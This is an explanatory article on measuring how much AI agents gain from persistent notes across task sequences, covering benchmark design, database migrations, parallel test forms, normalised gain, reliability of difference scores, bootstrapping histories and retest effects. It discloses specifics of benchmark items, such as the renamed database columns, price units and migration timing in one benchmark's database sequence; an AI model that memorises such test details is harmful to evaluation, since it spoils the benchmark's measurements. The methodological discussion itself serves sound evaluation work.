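Two of the researchers check each proposed sequence against these conditions. Two or three experts in the field then judge whether the work is realistic, whether early discoveries help later, and whether the improvement would be large enough to see. Each expert spends about two hours on a round of review. Their approval doesn't prove that an agent can learn from the sequence. In one sequence, the agent estimates survival from a fictional disease using five studies with different biases. The experts agreed that an agent could learn the pattern behind the data, but none of the systems the researchers tried has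 managed it, so either the agents are poor learners or the experts were too optimistic.

An evaluator can narrow this down by first testing the agent with the highest level of help, a full written description of the structure. Even if that raises the agent's scores, someone still has to show that the structure can be inferred from the tasks, perhaps by having a person work through them.

### Forty questions about one database

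In the benchmark's database sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon reviews of office products, electronics and musical instruments. It gets no description of the ten tables, and the researchers made their structure hard to guess. They shortened the column names, so "price" became "prc" and the mark for a verified purchase became "vrf". They stored electronics prices in whole cents and the other prices in dollars. They also added misleading columns, including an out-of-date average rating that covers only 30% of the office products.

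For each question, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers. A correct answer after q queries scores 1 − q/15, and a wrong answer scores 0. Question 8 is about the number of verified purchases in electronics. An agent that has noted the right table and column needs one query and scores 14/15, or 0.93. The researchers estimate that an agent without notes needs two or three queries, for a score of 0.87 or 0.80. A wrong answer lowers the score far more than an extra query does. A note that turns a wrong answer into a correct one after a single query adds as much to the total score as notes that save one query on each of 14 questions.

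After question 20, the researchers migrate the database, as a company might when it replaces old software. They add a column of updated prices to the electronics data and keep the old column. They also move the dates of musical instrument reviews to new year and month columns and blank out 30% of the old entries. The notes in this table are invented, but the facts behind them come from the benchmark.

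| Note | Questions 1–20 | Questions 21–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified purchases in electronics: table g2_reviews, vrf = 1 | Saves a query or two | Still correct |
| Electronics prices: column prc, in cents | Prevents errors by a factor of 100 | Leads to old prices |
| Musical instrument review dates: column ts | Saves queries | Misses 30% of the reviews |
| Prices are in cents | Wrong for two of the three groups | Still wrong for those groups |

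The notes on electronics prices and review dates do the most harm after the migration, because the old queries still run and return plausible numbers. A note about a table that no longer exists would at least cause an error message. The last note was harmful from the start, because the agent saw one group of products and wrote a rule for all of them.

A better note would include how the agent knows: "Electronics prices: prc, in cents. Checked at question 5 against three products. Check again if the columns change." Without such a record, the agent can later mistake a guess for a fact. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that inferred from a bar on the screen how many moves it had. The agent wrote the number under the heading "CONFIRMED MECHANICS" and relied on it from then on.

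It is unclear how much warning the agents get about the migration. In the paper, detecting it is part of the agent's job, but Asawa said in an August 2026 talk that the model is told about it. This matters to anyone who copies the design, because without a warning an agent has to suspect answers that look normal, as well as work out which notes are now false.

### Controlling what one task can teach another

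The database questions all draw on the same hidden facts, but the benchmark does not specify which earlier question helps with which later one. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) ensures that later tasks in its "compositional" streams can reuse a partial solution, a piece of evidence or a way of working from earlier ones. It does not ensure this in its "naive" streams.

The researchers compared several designs for agent memory on coding, research and language-reasoning tasks. The naive streams did little to separate good designs from bad ones, whereas the compositional streams showed clearer differences in how well each design took in new experience. This supports Asawa's case against chaining. But on the naive streams and a set of held-out tasks, gains were often small, and some memory designs made the agent worse. An evaluator who ran only compositional streams could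 miss that harm, so it makes sense to run both kinds of stream.

A designer may also be wrong about which tasks help each other. *PATH-Bench* (2026) instead estimates how much having one task in context helps the model with another. It does this in both directions, because learning A may help with B even if B doesn't help with A. It then varies the history H, the ordered list of tasks the agent does before a fixed probe task q. The agent's expected score on q after H is written P_q(H). Helpful tasks should raise this score, and if irrelevant tasks lower it, the agent has a problem with interference. However, help in context is only a rough upper limit on help from notes, because the agent may not have written down the useful part.

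### Ladders of professional work

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses longer pieces of work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each a ladder of five assignments in the same job. In one ladder, the agent works for a team whose chips contain an old version of an open-source processor core. The agent first lists the bug fixes that the team has missed. It then uses the list to explain why a counter gives wrong readings. In the third assignment, it adapts the fixes to the old core and reruns its earlier tests. It then does a security review, and finally writes a notice to customers about faults in two chips already on the market.

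The later assignments can draw on five kinds of knowledge from earlier ones: tool skills, data and files, strategies, a user's preferences, and the rules of a profession. Such a sequence is probably closer to an employee's first months than 40 questions about one database.

The scoring makes learning harder to see. An agent must pass one level to reach the next, and passing requires meeting every item on a checklist that averages 27 items. With one chance to revise failed work, the median configuration passed the first level of 62.5% of the ladders and completed 8.3% of them. An agent that neither learned nor forgot anything would show a similar drop. If it had a 62.5% chance of passing each level it reached, it would complete all five levels of 0.625⁵, or 9.5%, of the ladders. The later levels are also harder by design.

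The benchmark lets an evaluator start at any level with the earlier files supplied, so a copy of the agent with notes from levels 1 to 3 and a copy without notes can both attempt level 4. Both copies need the same files. Otherwise, the copy without notes could do worse because it lacks a document, such as the list of bug fixes, rather than because it lacks experience. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring what agents retain across tasks would take a matched run that resets the harness before each task.

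### Detecting reuse, forgetting and transfer

A sequence can reveal forgetting only if something from earlier comes back after a gap. The poker sequence in *Continual Learning Bench* does this well. The agent plays 20 hands against an opponent who calls every bet, then 30 against an aggressive opponent, then ten more against the first. If the agent has to relearn that the first opponent never folds, it has lost the note, overwritten it or failed to find it. The evaluator needs to know which, and can usually find out by reading the notes.

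Testing transfer requires new problems that share a method with the old ones but none of their facts. An agent that has recorded every column of one database may be no better at exploring a different one.

| Design | Reuse | Forgetting | Transfer to new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Continual Learning Bench* | Yes | Yes, when an old opponent returns | Partly, when the codebase or opponent changes |
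| AgentCL | Yes, in compositional streams | Shows harm from memory, which may have other causes | Yes, on held-out tasks |
| *Continual Learning Exam* | Yes, with an added reset run | Partly, when a late level needs early work | Partly, through new assignments in the same job |

### Parallel forms

Scores from the start and end of a sequence are comparable only if the tasks are equally hard. Psychologists have the same problem when they test a person twice, and they usually handle it by writing parallel forms, which are different sets of questions built to measure the same ability at the same difficulty. Strictly, two forms are parallel if every person has the same true score on both and the random errors have the same variance. Nobody can observe a true score, so testers check for the results that parallel forms should produce: equal averages, equal spread, and equal correlations with other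 tests.

For agents, later questions should need the same facts as earlier ones but have different answers. An early question might ask for the number of verified purchases of electronics in March 2015, and a later one for the number in August 2016. The first answer is no use for the second question, but knowing the table, the columns and the date format still helps. A program can produce such variants in bulk. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026), for instance, generates a new grid each time a puzzle returns, so that no stored answer fits.

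An agent could still save the query for March 2015 and change the date. That is a real skill, and the evaluator may want to count it. An evaluator who wants to prevent this reuse can recombine the facts. If early questions combine fact A with B and fact C with D, later ones can combine A with C and B with D. The later questions then take the same number of steps and use only facts the agent has met, but no stored query fits them.

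Evaluators can use stateless runs to check whether two forms are equally hard. Suppose copies of the agent without notes succeed in 42 of 100 runs on form 1 and 45 of 100 on form 2. The standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly −11 to +17. The forms could be equally hard, or they could differ by more than the effect of the notes. Showing that they differ by less than 5 points would take about 760 runs of each form, even if the two scores were identical.

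Swapping the forms takes less work. Half the copies get form 1 early and form 2 late, and the other half get them in the reverse order. If form 2 is slightly easier, it raises the late scores in one half and the early scores in the other, so the difference cancels out in the average.

Even if an agent scores equally on both forms without notes, notes may help more on one than on the other. The agent may fail one form because it doesn't know the database and the other because the arithmetic is hard, which no note about the database will fix. The evaluator should therefore run both forms again with a correct description of the database's structure in the context and check that the scores rise by similar amounts. The results of both checks apply only to the agent tested, since questions that are equally hard for one model may not be for another.

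### Rotating the order

If the tasks always run in the same order, one early task that happens to help with later ones can look like a general ability to learn. AhaBench guarded against this by rotating the order of its seven stories. With four blocks of tasks, the evaluator can use the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each block then appears once in every position and directly follows every other block once. A simple rotation (ABCD, BCDA and so on) would also balance the positions, but B would directly follow A in three of the four runs, so the effect of A on B would distort the result.

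For most sequences, *Continual Learning Bench* reorders the questions only within each stage. In the database sequence, the questions before and after the migration are shuffled separately, and the migration always comes after question 20. In other benchmarks, the order of the whole sequence matters. *SWE-Bench-CL* (Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal, 2025) arranges real software issues from GitHub by date, and shuffling them would destroy the history that the test is about. *ContinualSkillBench* arranges 100 linked subtasks in each of five fields from easy to hard, so an agent's raw score could fall while it is learning. In both cases, the evaluator has to compare the agent's score on each task with the score from a stateless run on the same task.

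Averaging over task orders can hide differences in improvement that matter to users. *AgentStream* (2026) tested five methods of learning from experience on streams of tasks that ranged from a single field to a mixture of several. How reliably agents improved depended on the kind of stream, and no method was best on every kind. If an agent gains 15 points in one order and loses 5 in another, the evaluator should report both results as well as the average gain of 5 points.

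### Feedback, length and change

The amount of feedback should match what the agent would get at work. The survival sequence gives no scores, so the agent has to learn from agreement between the studies. With too little feedback, the notes fill up with untested or contradictory claims, and copies of the agent with correct notes do far better than copies that wrote their own. With too much, the notes consist mostly of solutions supplied by the grader, and the gain shrinks or disappears once the evaluator reports only "right" or "wrong". *Continual Learning Exam* gives an intermediate amount, naming the checklist category in which the work failed but hiding the individual items.

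Feedback can also be false. The grading model's verdicts on the exam matched those of human graders on 96.86% of checklist items. If its errors were independent, it would misjudge at least one item in about 58% of levels with 27 items. Errors probably cluster in a few difficult levels, so the true share should be lower, but an agent may still write down a lesson from a mistaken verdict. If two gradings of the same work disagree, that is a warning sign of such a mistake. The agent must also receive the verdict before writing its notes, or it may save a failed method as a success.

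The sequences in *Continual Learning Bench* range from 12 to 120 tasks, with 301 tasks in all. A sequence is too short if the gain is still rising at the last task. It is longer than necessary if the gain has been flat for half the run, unless the evaluator wants to check for a later decline. How often the agent can reuse what it learned matters more than the number of tasks. If each hidden fact matters in only two of 40 questions, the agent gets one chance to use each note.

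A change in the environment should make some notes false without making the work harder. If the stateless score also drops at the change, the new version is more difficult. If neither score moves, either the change didn't affect anything the agent had written down or the agent adapted perfectly, and the evaluator can read the notes to find out which. The evaluator should also include events that look like lasting changes but aren't. In the radio sequence of *Continual Learning Bench*, transmitters go silent for long periods and then return, so an agent that deletes its record of a silent transmitter loses points. Together, the radio sequence and the database migration penalise both an agent that never discards a note and one that discards everything at the first surprise.

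Evaluators also need to account for changes to the harness. Salesforce's *EvoHarnessBench* adds tools, written skills and specialist sub-agents in stages while keeping the tasks comparable. The agents carried no notes forward, but they sometimes failed tasks they had solved before because they had more options to choose from. An evaluator who updates the tools halfway through a retest could easily mistake this for bad memory. A stateless run with the new tools would show whether the tools were the cause.

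### Whether real work repeats this much

Every choice so far gives the agent something to learn. Froger and colleagues argue that sequences built to reward learning cannot show whether notes help with ordinary tasks. The experts who reviewed *Continual Learning Bench* confirmed that its tasks were realistic, but such tasks may still be rare.

Real tasks can still be unrepresentative of an agent's work if someone selects them. For the benchmark's coding sequence, the researchers took 19 real issues from two software projects. They kept issues with a long description and a code change of 8 to 300 lines, and left out those that touched only documentation or tests. From the rest, they chose a recent period of at most a year with no gap longer than 120 days. These filters are sensible for a test of learning, but an agent at work would also get vague requests, trivial fixes, and issues that arrive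 after a five-month gap.

Logs of real tasks could show how much this matters. An evaluator would choose a period from one customer's log before looking at its contents and keep every task in order. Reviewers would then list the facts each task requires but its request does not supply, and mark whether an earlier task had revealed them. Suppose 15% of the logged tasks and 90% of the designed ones depend on facts revealed earlier. If a relevant note raises the success rate on a task by 20 percentage points, and having only irrelevant notes lowers it by 2, the expected gain is 17.8 points in the designed sequence and 1.3 in the log. Running the agent on the logged tasks with and without its notes would test the prediction for the log.

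Logs have biases too. People stop giving an agent the kinds of work it fails at, so those tasks disappear from the logs. People who use an agent without memory also learn to repeat the background in every request, which makes notes look less useful than they would be if users could rely on them. A test sequence can also understate how often facts recur, because an agent that handles thousands of tasks a year may meet the same fact more often than a sequence of 40 questions allows, even if only a small share of its work repeats.

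A designed sequence of tasks is still better for finding out whether an agent can learn at all, which matters most when the ability in question is dangerous. A company that wants to know how much notes will help with its own work needs a log of that work.

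## Computing the gain from notes and its error

The evaluator tests an agent with its notes on a sequence of tasks, and tests copies of it without notes on the same tasks. Each task then has two scores, and the difference between them is the gain from notes. This gain is easy to compute, but it is harder to tell how much of it is due to chance and whether one agent's gain is really larger than another's. Psychologists argued for decades about whether to use differences between test scores at all, and much of what they worked out also applies to agents.

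### Gain and normalised gain

The gain on task t is the stateful reward minus the stateless reward:

gain(t) = stateful reward(t) − stateless reward(t)

The reward may be 1 for success and 0 for failure, or a graded score. *Continual Learning Bench* uses this definition because a task's difficulty affects both runs equally and so cancels out in the subtraction.

Averaging the gain over all tasks gives one number per sequence, but these numbers may be on different scales. The benchmark scores database questions from 0 to 1 and poker by the average profit per hand, measured in big blinds (compulsory bets of ten chips). To compare them, it divides each gain by the largest gain the stateless score left possible:

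normalised gain = (stateful mean − stateless mean) / (maximum − stateless mean)

On the 40 database questions, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code scored 8.2 points in total without its earlier experience and 22.05 with it. It gained 13.85 points out of a possible 31.8, a normalised gain of 0.44. The maximum score is partly a judgment. For poker, the researchers simulated an expert who knows each opponent's strategy and used that player's average winnings as the maximum. If they set a maximum too high, every normalised gain on that sequence is too close to zero.

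The measure comes from physics teaching. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, collected results from 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students, who took a test of basic mechanics before and after the course. Class averages on the first test ran from 18% to 71%. Classes that started high had little room to improve, and the raw gain had a correlation of −0.49 with the starting score. For the normalised gain the correlation was 0.02, so Hake could compare a weak high-school class with a strong university one. The 14 traditional lecture courses had an average normalised gain of 0.23, and the 48 courses built around discussion and hands-on work had 0.48. (Hake had asked teachers to send in their results, and he warns that this favours courses with high gains.)

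The near-zero correlation was found in physics classes and doesn't follow from the formula, so an evaluator comparing agents with very different stateless scores should check whether it holds for them too. The baselines also differ, because Hake compared students with themselves before the course, whereas the stateless run shows how the agent would have done on the same tasks without its experience.

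### Close to the maximum

Suppose an agent does two kinds of task, each with a maximum score of 1.

| Kind of task | Stateless mean | Stateful mean | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.40 | 0.55 | +0.15 | 0.15 / 0.60 = +0.25 |
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.05 | −0.05 / 0.10 = −0.50 |

If the scores are success rates, the notes removed a quarter of the failures on the hard tasks and increased the failures on the easy ones by half, from 10 in 100 to 15 in 100. This description is fair, and it is useful if failures have serious consequences. But averaging the normalised gains in the last column is misleading, because the average is −0.125 even though the agent's average score over both kinds of task rose from 0.65 to 0.70. Normalised gain cannot exceed 1, but it has no lower limit. A fall from 0.99 to 0.94 gives −5, and one such result could outweigh good results on several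 other sequences.

Dividing by a small number magnifies chance errors as well. If each mean has a standard error of 0.03 and the errors are independent, the standard error of the normalised gain G is roughly

0.03 × √(1 + (1 − G)²) / (1 − stateless mean).

This is 0.06 for the hard tasks and 0.54 for the easy ones, so the −0.50 is compatible with no harm.

An agent can also have a large gain and still perform poorly. In the survival sequence of *Continual Learning Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of the 12 systems and the lowest score. Its total was −0.78 with notes and −1.58 without them, while other systems scored up to 0.96. Evaluators should therefore always report the stateful and stateless means next to the gain and the normalised gain.

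### Error in the stateless score

*Continual Learning Bench* ran most systems five times with their history, usually shuffling the tasks within each stage. It ran the stateless version only once, because task order cannot affect an agent without memory. But a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a single stateless run still contains chance error. The benchmark's tables leave out this baseline error, since they give the same standard error for a system's score and for its gain.

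For example, on the 19 coding issues, GPT-5.4 with Mem0, a system that extracts memories and retrieves the most relevant ones, gained 2.98 points with a standard error of 1.10. With only five runs, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side rather than the usual 1.96, so it goes from about −0.1 to 6.0. Suppose the stateless total also varies from run to run, with a standard deviation of 1.5 (an invented figure, because a single run cannot show this variation). The standard error of the gain would then rise to √(1.10² + 1.5²) = 1.86, and the interval would be much wider.

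If stateful and stateless totals have the same standard deviation σ, five stateful runs and one stateless run give the gain a standard error of σ × √(1/5 + 1), or 1.10σ. Three runs of each kind, also six in total, give 0.82σ. Stateful totals usually vary more, because the notes differ between runs as well as the answers, so the best split has somewhat more stateful runs than stateless ones.

Using the same tasks in both runs reduces the error further. If the stateful run got harder tasks, the difference in difficulty would count as a loss from notes. Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, call two scores linked when they come from the same conditions of testing, such as one sitting or one observer. Linked scores tend to rise and fall together, which lowers the variance of their difference, because that variance is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance.

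### The case against difference scores

Psychologists call a set of scores reliable if most of the variation between people reflects real differences between them. Reliability is the share of the variance that is not measurement error. If two tests have equal variances and independent errors, the reliability of the difference between them is

(average reliability of the tests − correlation between the tests) / (1 − correlation between the tests).

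The difference between two test scores can be unreliable even when both tests are reliable. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.80, and each has a reliability of 0.90 and a variance of 100, of which 10 is error. The covariance is 80, so the variance of the difference is 100 + 100 − 160 = 40. The error variances add up to 20, which is half the variance of the difference, so its reliability is 0.50. Reliability falls because the subtraction removes most of the variation in people's ability, which both tests measure well, but none of the error.

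Frederic Lord, a test theorist, proposed estimating each person's true change from a weighted combination of both scores. His method uses the second score to improve the estimate of the first, because among people with the same first score, those who do better on the second test are more likely to have been unlucky on the first. Cronbach and Furby refined Lord's method and then advised against using gain scores for most purposes, "no matter how they may be adjusted or refined".

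Their advice has exceptions. They say the difference between a group's two means is the best available estimate of its average change. For a randomised experiment, they recommend comparing the final scores of the treated and untreated groups. A test with stateful and stateless runs is close to such an experiment, because the two sets of copies are identical until one set acquires notes. Their objections therefore hardly apply to the gain of a single agent but do apply when an evaluator ranks several agents by gain.

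### A precise gain can still rank agents badly

David Rogosa and John Willett answered the critics in 1983. They used an algebraic argument and a worked example to dispute the "myth" that difference scores are always unreliable, according to the Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change*. In *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* (1996), Williams and Zimmerman show that the usual formula assumes the least favourable case. Teaching often spreads out people's scores, because some benefit more than others. If scores on the second test in the example above had twice the standard deviation of those on the first, with the same reliabilities and correlation, the reliability of the difference would be 0.72 instead of 0.50.

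Reliability measures how well scores separate people, which is different from how precisely they measure each person's change. Linda Collins made this point with an example in which everybody changes by the same amount. Williams and Zimmerman accept it in *Commentary on the Commentaries of Collins and Humphreys*, with the small correction that the reliability in her example is exactly zero if there is any error. Similarly, if five agents each gain 10 points, measured to within half a point, ranking them would be pointless because repeating the test would shuffle the order. Yet a company considering any one of them would know almost exactly how many points its notes add. *Reliability of measurement and power of significance tests based on differences* (1993) explains why a test can detect a change even when reliability is low. Reliability depends on how large the real differences are relative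 to the error, while the power to detect a change depends on their absolute size.

Someone deciding whether to deploy one agent should therefore look at the standard error of its gain. Someone comparing agents also needs to know whether their gains differ by more than random error would produce. A simple check is to compare the spread of the gains with their typical random error. In Hake's survey, nine of the traditional courses for which he could calculate the random error had normalised gains with a standard deviation of 0.03. The typical random error of one course was 0.04, so the courses may not have differed at all. In 24 of the interactive courses the standard deviation was 0.12 with the same typical error, so chance accounts for only about a ninth of the variance. The rest could come from better teaching or from uneven testing conditions. An evaluator can make the same check before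 publishing a ranking of agents.

Comparing two agents' gains takes more data than measuring one agent's gain because the comparison involves four means instead of two. If each mean has an independent standard error of 3 points, each gain has a standard error of 4.2 points and the difference between the gains has a standard error of 6 points. An apparent lead of 8 points would then be weak evidence that one agent gains more. The top-ranked agent has also probably been lucky, and a simple version of Lord's correction adjusts for this. If the average gain is 5 points, the leader gained 15 points and the reliability of the gains is 0.50, the correction moves the leader's estimated gain halfway back to the average, to 10 points.

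### Tasks chosen because the agent failed them

Testing notes only on the tasks that an agent failed, which leave the most room to improve, can overstate the gain, because the agent failed some of them by chance and would probably solve some on a second try even without notes. Suppose an agent without notes has an 80% chance of success on each of 50 tasks and a 20% chance on each of another 50. In one run it will fail about 10 of the easier tasks and 40 of the harder ones. If it tries those 50 tasks again, still without notes, it should solve about 8 of the easier ones and 8 of the harder ones, which raises its score on them from 0% to 32% even though it has learned nothing.

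Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Evaluators can correct for it by using one set of stateless runs to choose the tasks and another to measure the baseline. The new baseline would be about 32%, so a stateful score of 45% on the same tasks would indicate a gain of 13 points rather than 45. Separate baseline runs are also necessary when a designer discards candidate sequences because the agent's first scores on them were too high.

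Regression to the mean also distorts comparisons between agents. In *The Measurement of Change as the Study of the Rate of Change*, the estimated change equals the true change plus the error in the second measurement minus the error in the first. If an agent's stateless score is 5 points too low by chance, its measured gain will be 5 points too high, so the agent will seem both weaker without notes and better at learning from them than it is. Cronbach and Furby warn that raw gains tend to give this spurious advantage to people with low first scores. An evaluator who wants to know whether weaker agents benefit more from notes should classify agents as weak or strong using separate stateless runs that aren't used to calculate the gain.

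### Separating initial ability from later change

A gain from 50% to 60% may not represent the same amount of learning as a gain from 85% to 95%. In 1991 the psychologist Susan Embretson published a model that puts ability, change and task difficulty on a common scale. *Measuring and Validating Cognitive Modifiability as an Ability* (Embretson, 1992) applied the model to a test of mental paper-folding. Air Force recruits took one form of the test, practised with wooden models, took a second form, learned a strategy, and took a third form.

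The model gives each person an initial ability, θ₁, and a separate change for each later occasion, θ₂, θ₃ and so on. Task i has a difficulty bᵢ. The probability of solving it on occasion k is

P = exp(θ₁ + … + θₖ − bᵢ) / (1 + exp(θ₁ + … + θₖ − bᵢ)).

Ability is θ₁ on the first occasion, θ₁ + θ₂ on the second, and θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ on the third. For an agent, θ₁ could be its ability with no notes, θ₂ the change after ten sessions, and θ₃ the further change after another ten. If θ₁ is 0 and θ₂ is 1, the agent's ability is 0 with no notes and 1 after ten sessions.

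| Task | Without notes | After ten sessions | Raw gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (b = −2) | 88% | 95% | 7 points |
| Medium (b = 0) | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| Hard (b = 2) | 12% | 27% | 15 points |

The same amount of change produces three different raw gains, so an agent would look like a much better learner if tested on medium tasks than on easy ones. If bad notes piled up over the next ten sessions, θ₃ might be −0.5, and success on medium tasks would fall to 62%. The model also keeps the easy tasks from dominating the average in the earlier example with two kinds of task. If the tasks within each kind are equally difficult, the rise from 0.40 to 0.55 is a change of +0.61 and the fall from 0.90 to 0.85 is a change of −0.46.

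Embretson needed three groups of recruits, who took the three forms in different orders, to separate the difficulty of a form from the effect of training. The model cannot assign a number to someone who solves everything or nothing, so she had to leave out recruits with a perfect or zero score on any form, which reduced the sample from 582 to 504. Evaluators will have the same problem, because strong agents with good notes will often score 100%. The extra work may also make little difference to the results. Embretson reports that, on a fixed test, the model's estimates of change correlated at 0.953 with raw gains. The model helps most when agents start at very different levels or take tasks of different difficulty.

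Its assumptions are also harder to defend for agents than for recruits. Cho, Athay and Preacher (2013), in *Measuring change for a multidimensional test using a generalized explanatory longitudinal item response model*, used the same structure to follow 109 pupils through three mathematics tests. Before interpreting any change, they checked whether each question related to ability in the same way on every occasion. Notes could easily break that condition. A note about where a database stores its prices makes the price questions easy and leaves the others unchanged, so no single θ₂ describes the change. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, warn more generally that a link between an ability and its test items may hold in people but not in AI systems. For example, quick answers are a sign of intelligence in people, but small models often answer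 faster than large ones. An evaluator can start by checking whether the tasks keep roughly the same order of difficulty with and without notes.

The model also assumes that a person's answers are independent given ability and difficulty, which is not true of forty answers from an agent that relies on one set of notes.

### One history counts once

A history is one complete stateful run, from empty notes to the last task. One bad early note can affect every later result in a history, but a second history of the same agent may never contain that note. The evaluator therefore has only one independent observation per history.

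In an invented example, an agent goes through the same 40 tasks in ten separate histories. It solves these numbers of tasks:

26, 24, 27, 8, 25, 23, 28, 9, 26, 24

With notes, the agent averages 22 of 40, or 55%. Ten stateless runs average 16 of 40, or 40%, so the gain is 15 percentage points. In the fourth and eighth histories, the agent wrote down something false early and never corrected it.

Treating the 400 stateful results as independent gives a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 400), or 2.5 points, for the stateful mean. The ten totals have a standard deviation of 7.3 tasks, which gives a standard error of 7.3 / √10 = 2.3 tasks, or 5.7 points, more than twice as large. After adding the error in the stateless mean, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 1 to 29 points. Assuming independent tasks would have given 8 to 22.

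The 400 results contain about as much information as 75 independent ones. Lengthening each history would add little. If results within a history stayed equally correlated, doubling each history to 80 tasks would raise the figure from 75 to 82, while using the same number of task attempts to run 20 histories of 40 tasks would raise it to 150.

Educational researchers have measured the effect of a similar mistake. *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained from Nested Data within a Multivariate Generalizability Theory Framework* (Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough, 2025) analysed tests that 1,517 students, taught by 89 teachers in 32 school districts, took before and after a new teaching programme. Leaving the teachers out of the calculation underestimated the error in each district's gain and made the gains look more reliable than they were. Histories correspond to teachers here, because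 the tasks in one history share its notes just as the students in one class share a teacher.

The rule also applies to memory snapshots. If an evaluator starts 50 copies of an agent from one snapshot and gives each a different task, the results can give a precise estimate of how good that set of notes is. The evaluator needs snapshots from several histories to estimate how good the agent's notes usually are, because all 50 copies start with the same notes.

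### Resampling histories and planning their number

Resampling whole histories, a form of the bootstrap, gives an interval without any formula for the standard error. For the example above, the steps are:

1. Draw ten histories at random from the ten, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all 40 results of each history together.
2. Draw ten stateless runs in the same way.
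3. Calculate the gain and the normalised gain from these runs.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

About 11% of the draws contain neither of the two bad histories, and in those the agent solves about 63% of its tasks. About 12% contain four or more bad ones. The interval is wide because the evaluator does not know how common bad histories are. Shuffling individual tasks between histories would hide this uncertainty, since every artificial history would contain a similar mixture of good and bad results.

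Resampling cannot produce a kind of history that never occurred. If one history in five goes badly wrong, there is a 33% chance that a sample of five includes no bad one, and the interval will be far too narrow. An evaluator needs 14 histories for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure, and 59 if only one history in 20 goes wrong. When a bad history could do serious harm, the evaluator should use this calculation to choose how many histories to run, even if the average gain was already clear after ten.

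To plan for the average gain, the evaluator needs a rough idea of how much the totals vary. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of D points at the usual 5% level, the number of runs of each kind is about

7.84 × (variance of stateful scores + variance of stateless scores) / D².

In the example, the standard deviation is about 18 points for stateful scores and 8 for stateless ones. Detecting a gain of 15 points would take about 14 histories and 14 stateless runs. A gain of 10 points would take 31 of each, and a gain of 5 points about 123. These figures are slightly too low when the number of runs is small. A pilot with five histories also gives only a rough estimate of the variance. Even if the totals follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the pilot's estimate, so it makes sense to recalculate after ten or so histories.

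All of these histories use one sequence of tasks, so running more of them will only narrow the uncertainty about that sequence. An agent that gains 15 points on one company's database may gain nothing on another's. To make a claim about databases in general, the evaluator has to test several and resample the databases first, then the histories within each. An evaluator who has run 100 histories on one database and can afford 100 more would do better to run ten on each of ten new databases.

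## Ruling out retries, practice and stored answers

A gain too large to be due to chance can still have causes other than useful experience. The agent may have had more tries at the tasks, become used to the test format, or copied an answer from its notes. An evaluator needs a separate comparison to rule out each of these.

### What people gain from taking a test twice

People usually score higher the second time they take a test. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) combined 50 studies of cognitive ability tests with 134,436 participants and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations after statistical adjustment. That would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, or add about 4 points on an IQ scale. The gain was larger when people retook the identical test and when they received coaching.

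*Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) covered 122 studies with up to four sittings and found gains of similar size, which levelled off after the third sitting. But in tests of working memory, where people hold information in mind while processing it, *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests* (Scharfen, Jansen and Holling, 2018) found a gain of 0.28 standard deviations at the second sitting and further gains up to the fourth. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* (Scharfen, Blum and Holling, 2018) found that response times on tests of mental speed kept falling over four sittings without levelling off. An agent may likewise keep getting quicker after its success rate has stopped rising, so the evaluator should record steps and tokens as well as scores.

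Part of the gain from retaking a test comes from remembering particular questions. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) reports average gains from several meta-analyses of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when the second test is identical and 0.22 to 0.23 when it is an alternate form. More than half of the gain remains when the questions change. If the new questions differ only on the surface, the gain is often almost as large as with identical ones. Changing the names and dates in a question makes an agent's stored answer useless, but its stored method remains as useful as before.

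In people, the retest effect shrinks as the time between tests grows, although Sommer and Arendasy note that it can still be noticeable after several years. Unlike human memories, notes in a text file stay the same until something edits or deletes them, so waiting a month between tests will not by itself reduce an agent's retest effect.

### Whether practice improves general ability

*Different Perspectives on Retest Effects in the Context of Spatial Thinking* lists three common explanations for the retest effect. People may have improved the ability the test measures, learned tricks or answers that work only on that test, or become familiar with the material.

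Psychologists have debated the first explanation in terms of g, the general mental ability that tests of very different skills all partly measure. In *Score gains on g-loaded tests*, te Nijenhuis and colleagues (2007) concluded that the gains were not increases in g. If practice raised g, scores should rise most on the tests that reflect it most strongly, and they did not.

This argument doesn't fully exclude a rise in g. Suppose practice raises g by 0.1 standard deviations. That adds 0.08 to the score on a test whose g loading (a measure of how strongly the test reflects g) is 0.8, and 0.04 on a test whose loading is 0.4. If tricks specific to each test add 0.10 to the first score and 0.30 to the second, the total gains are 0.18 and 0.34. The test that reflects g less has gained more, even though g has risen.

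Researchers also disagree about whether a retest measures the same thing as the first test. Scharfen and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad in which retest scores reflected g less, and memory more, than first scores did. Sommer and Arendasy cite other studies in which retesting left the relation between the tests and g unchanged. They too conclude that the gains stay within the narrow skills the test exercises. A retest can be more accurate than the first test if anxiety or an unfamiliar format held people back the first time.

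An evaluator can measure how far a gain spreads, even though nobody has established a general ability factor (g) for agents. If an agent has worked on one database, the evaluator might repeat the same questions, then ask new questions about that database, and finally ask about a database the agent has never seen. A gain on only the repeated questions suggests that the agent stored the answers. If the gain extends to new questions about the same database but not to the unfamiliar one, the agent has learned that database, which may be enough for its owner.

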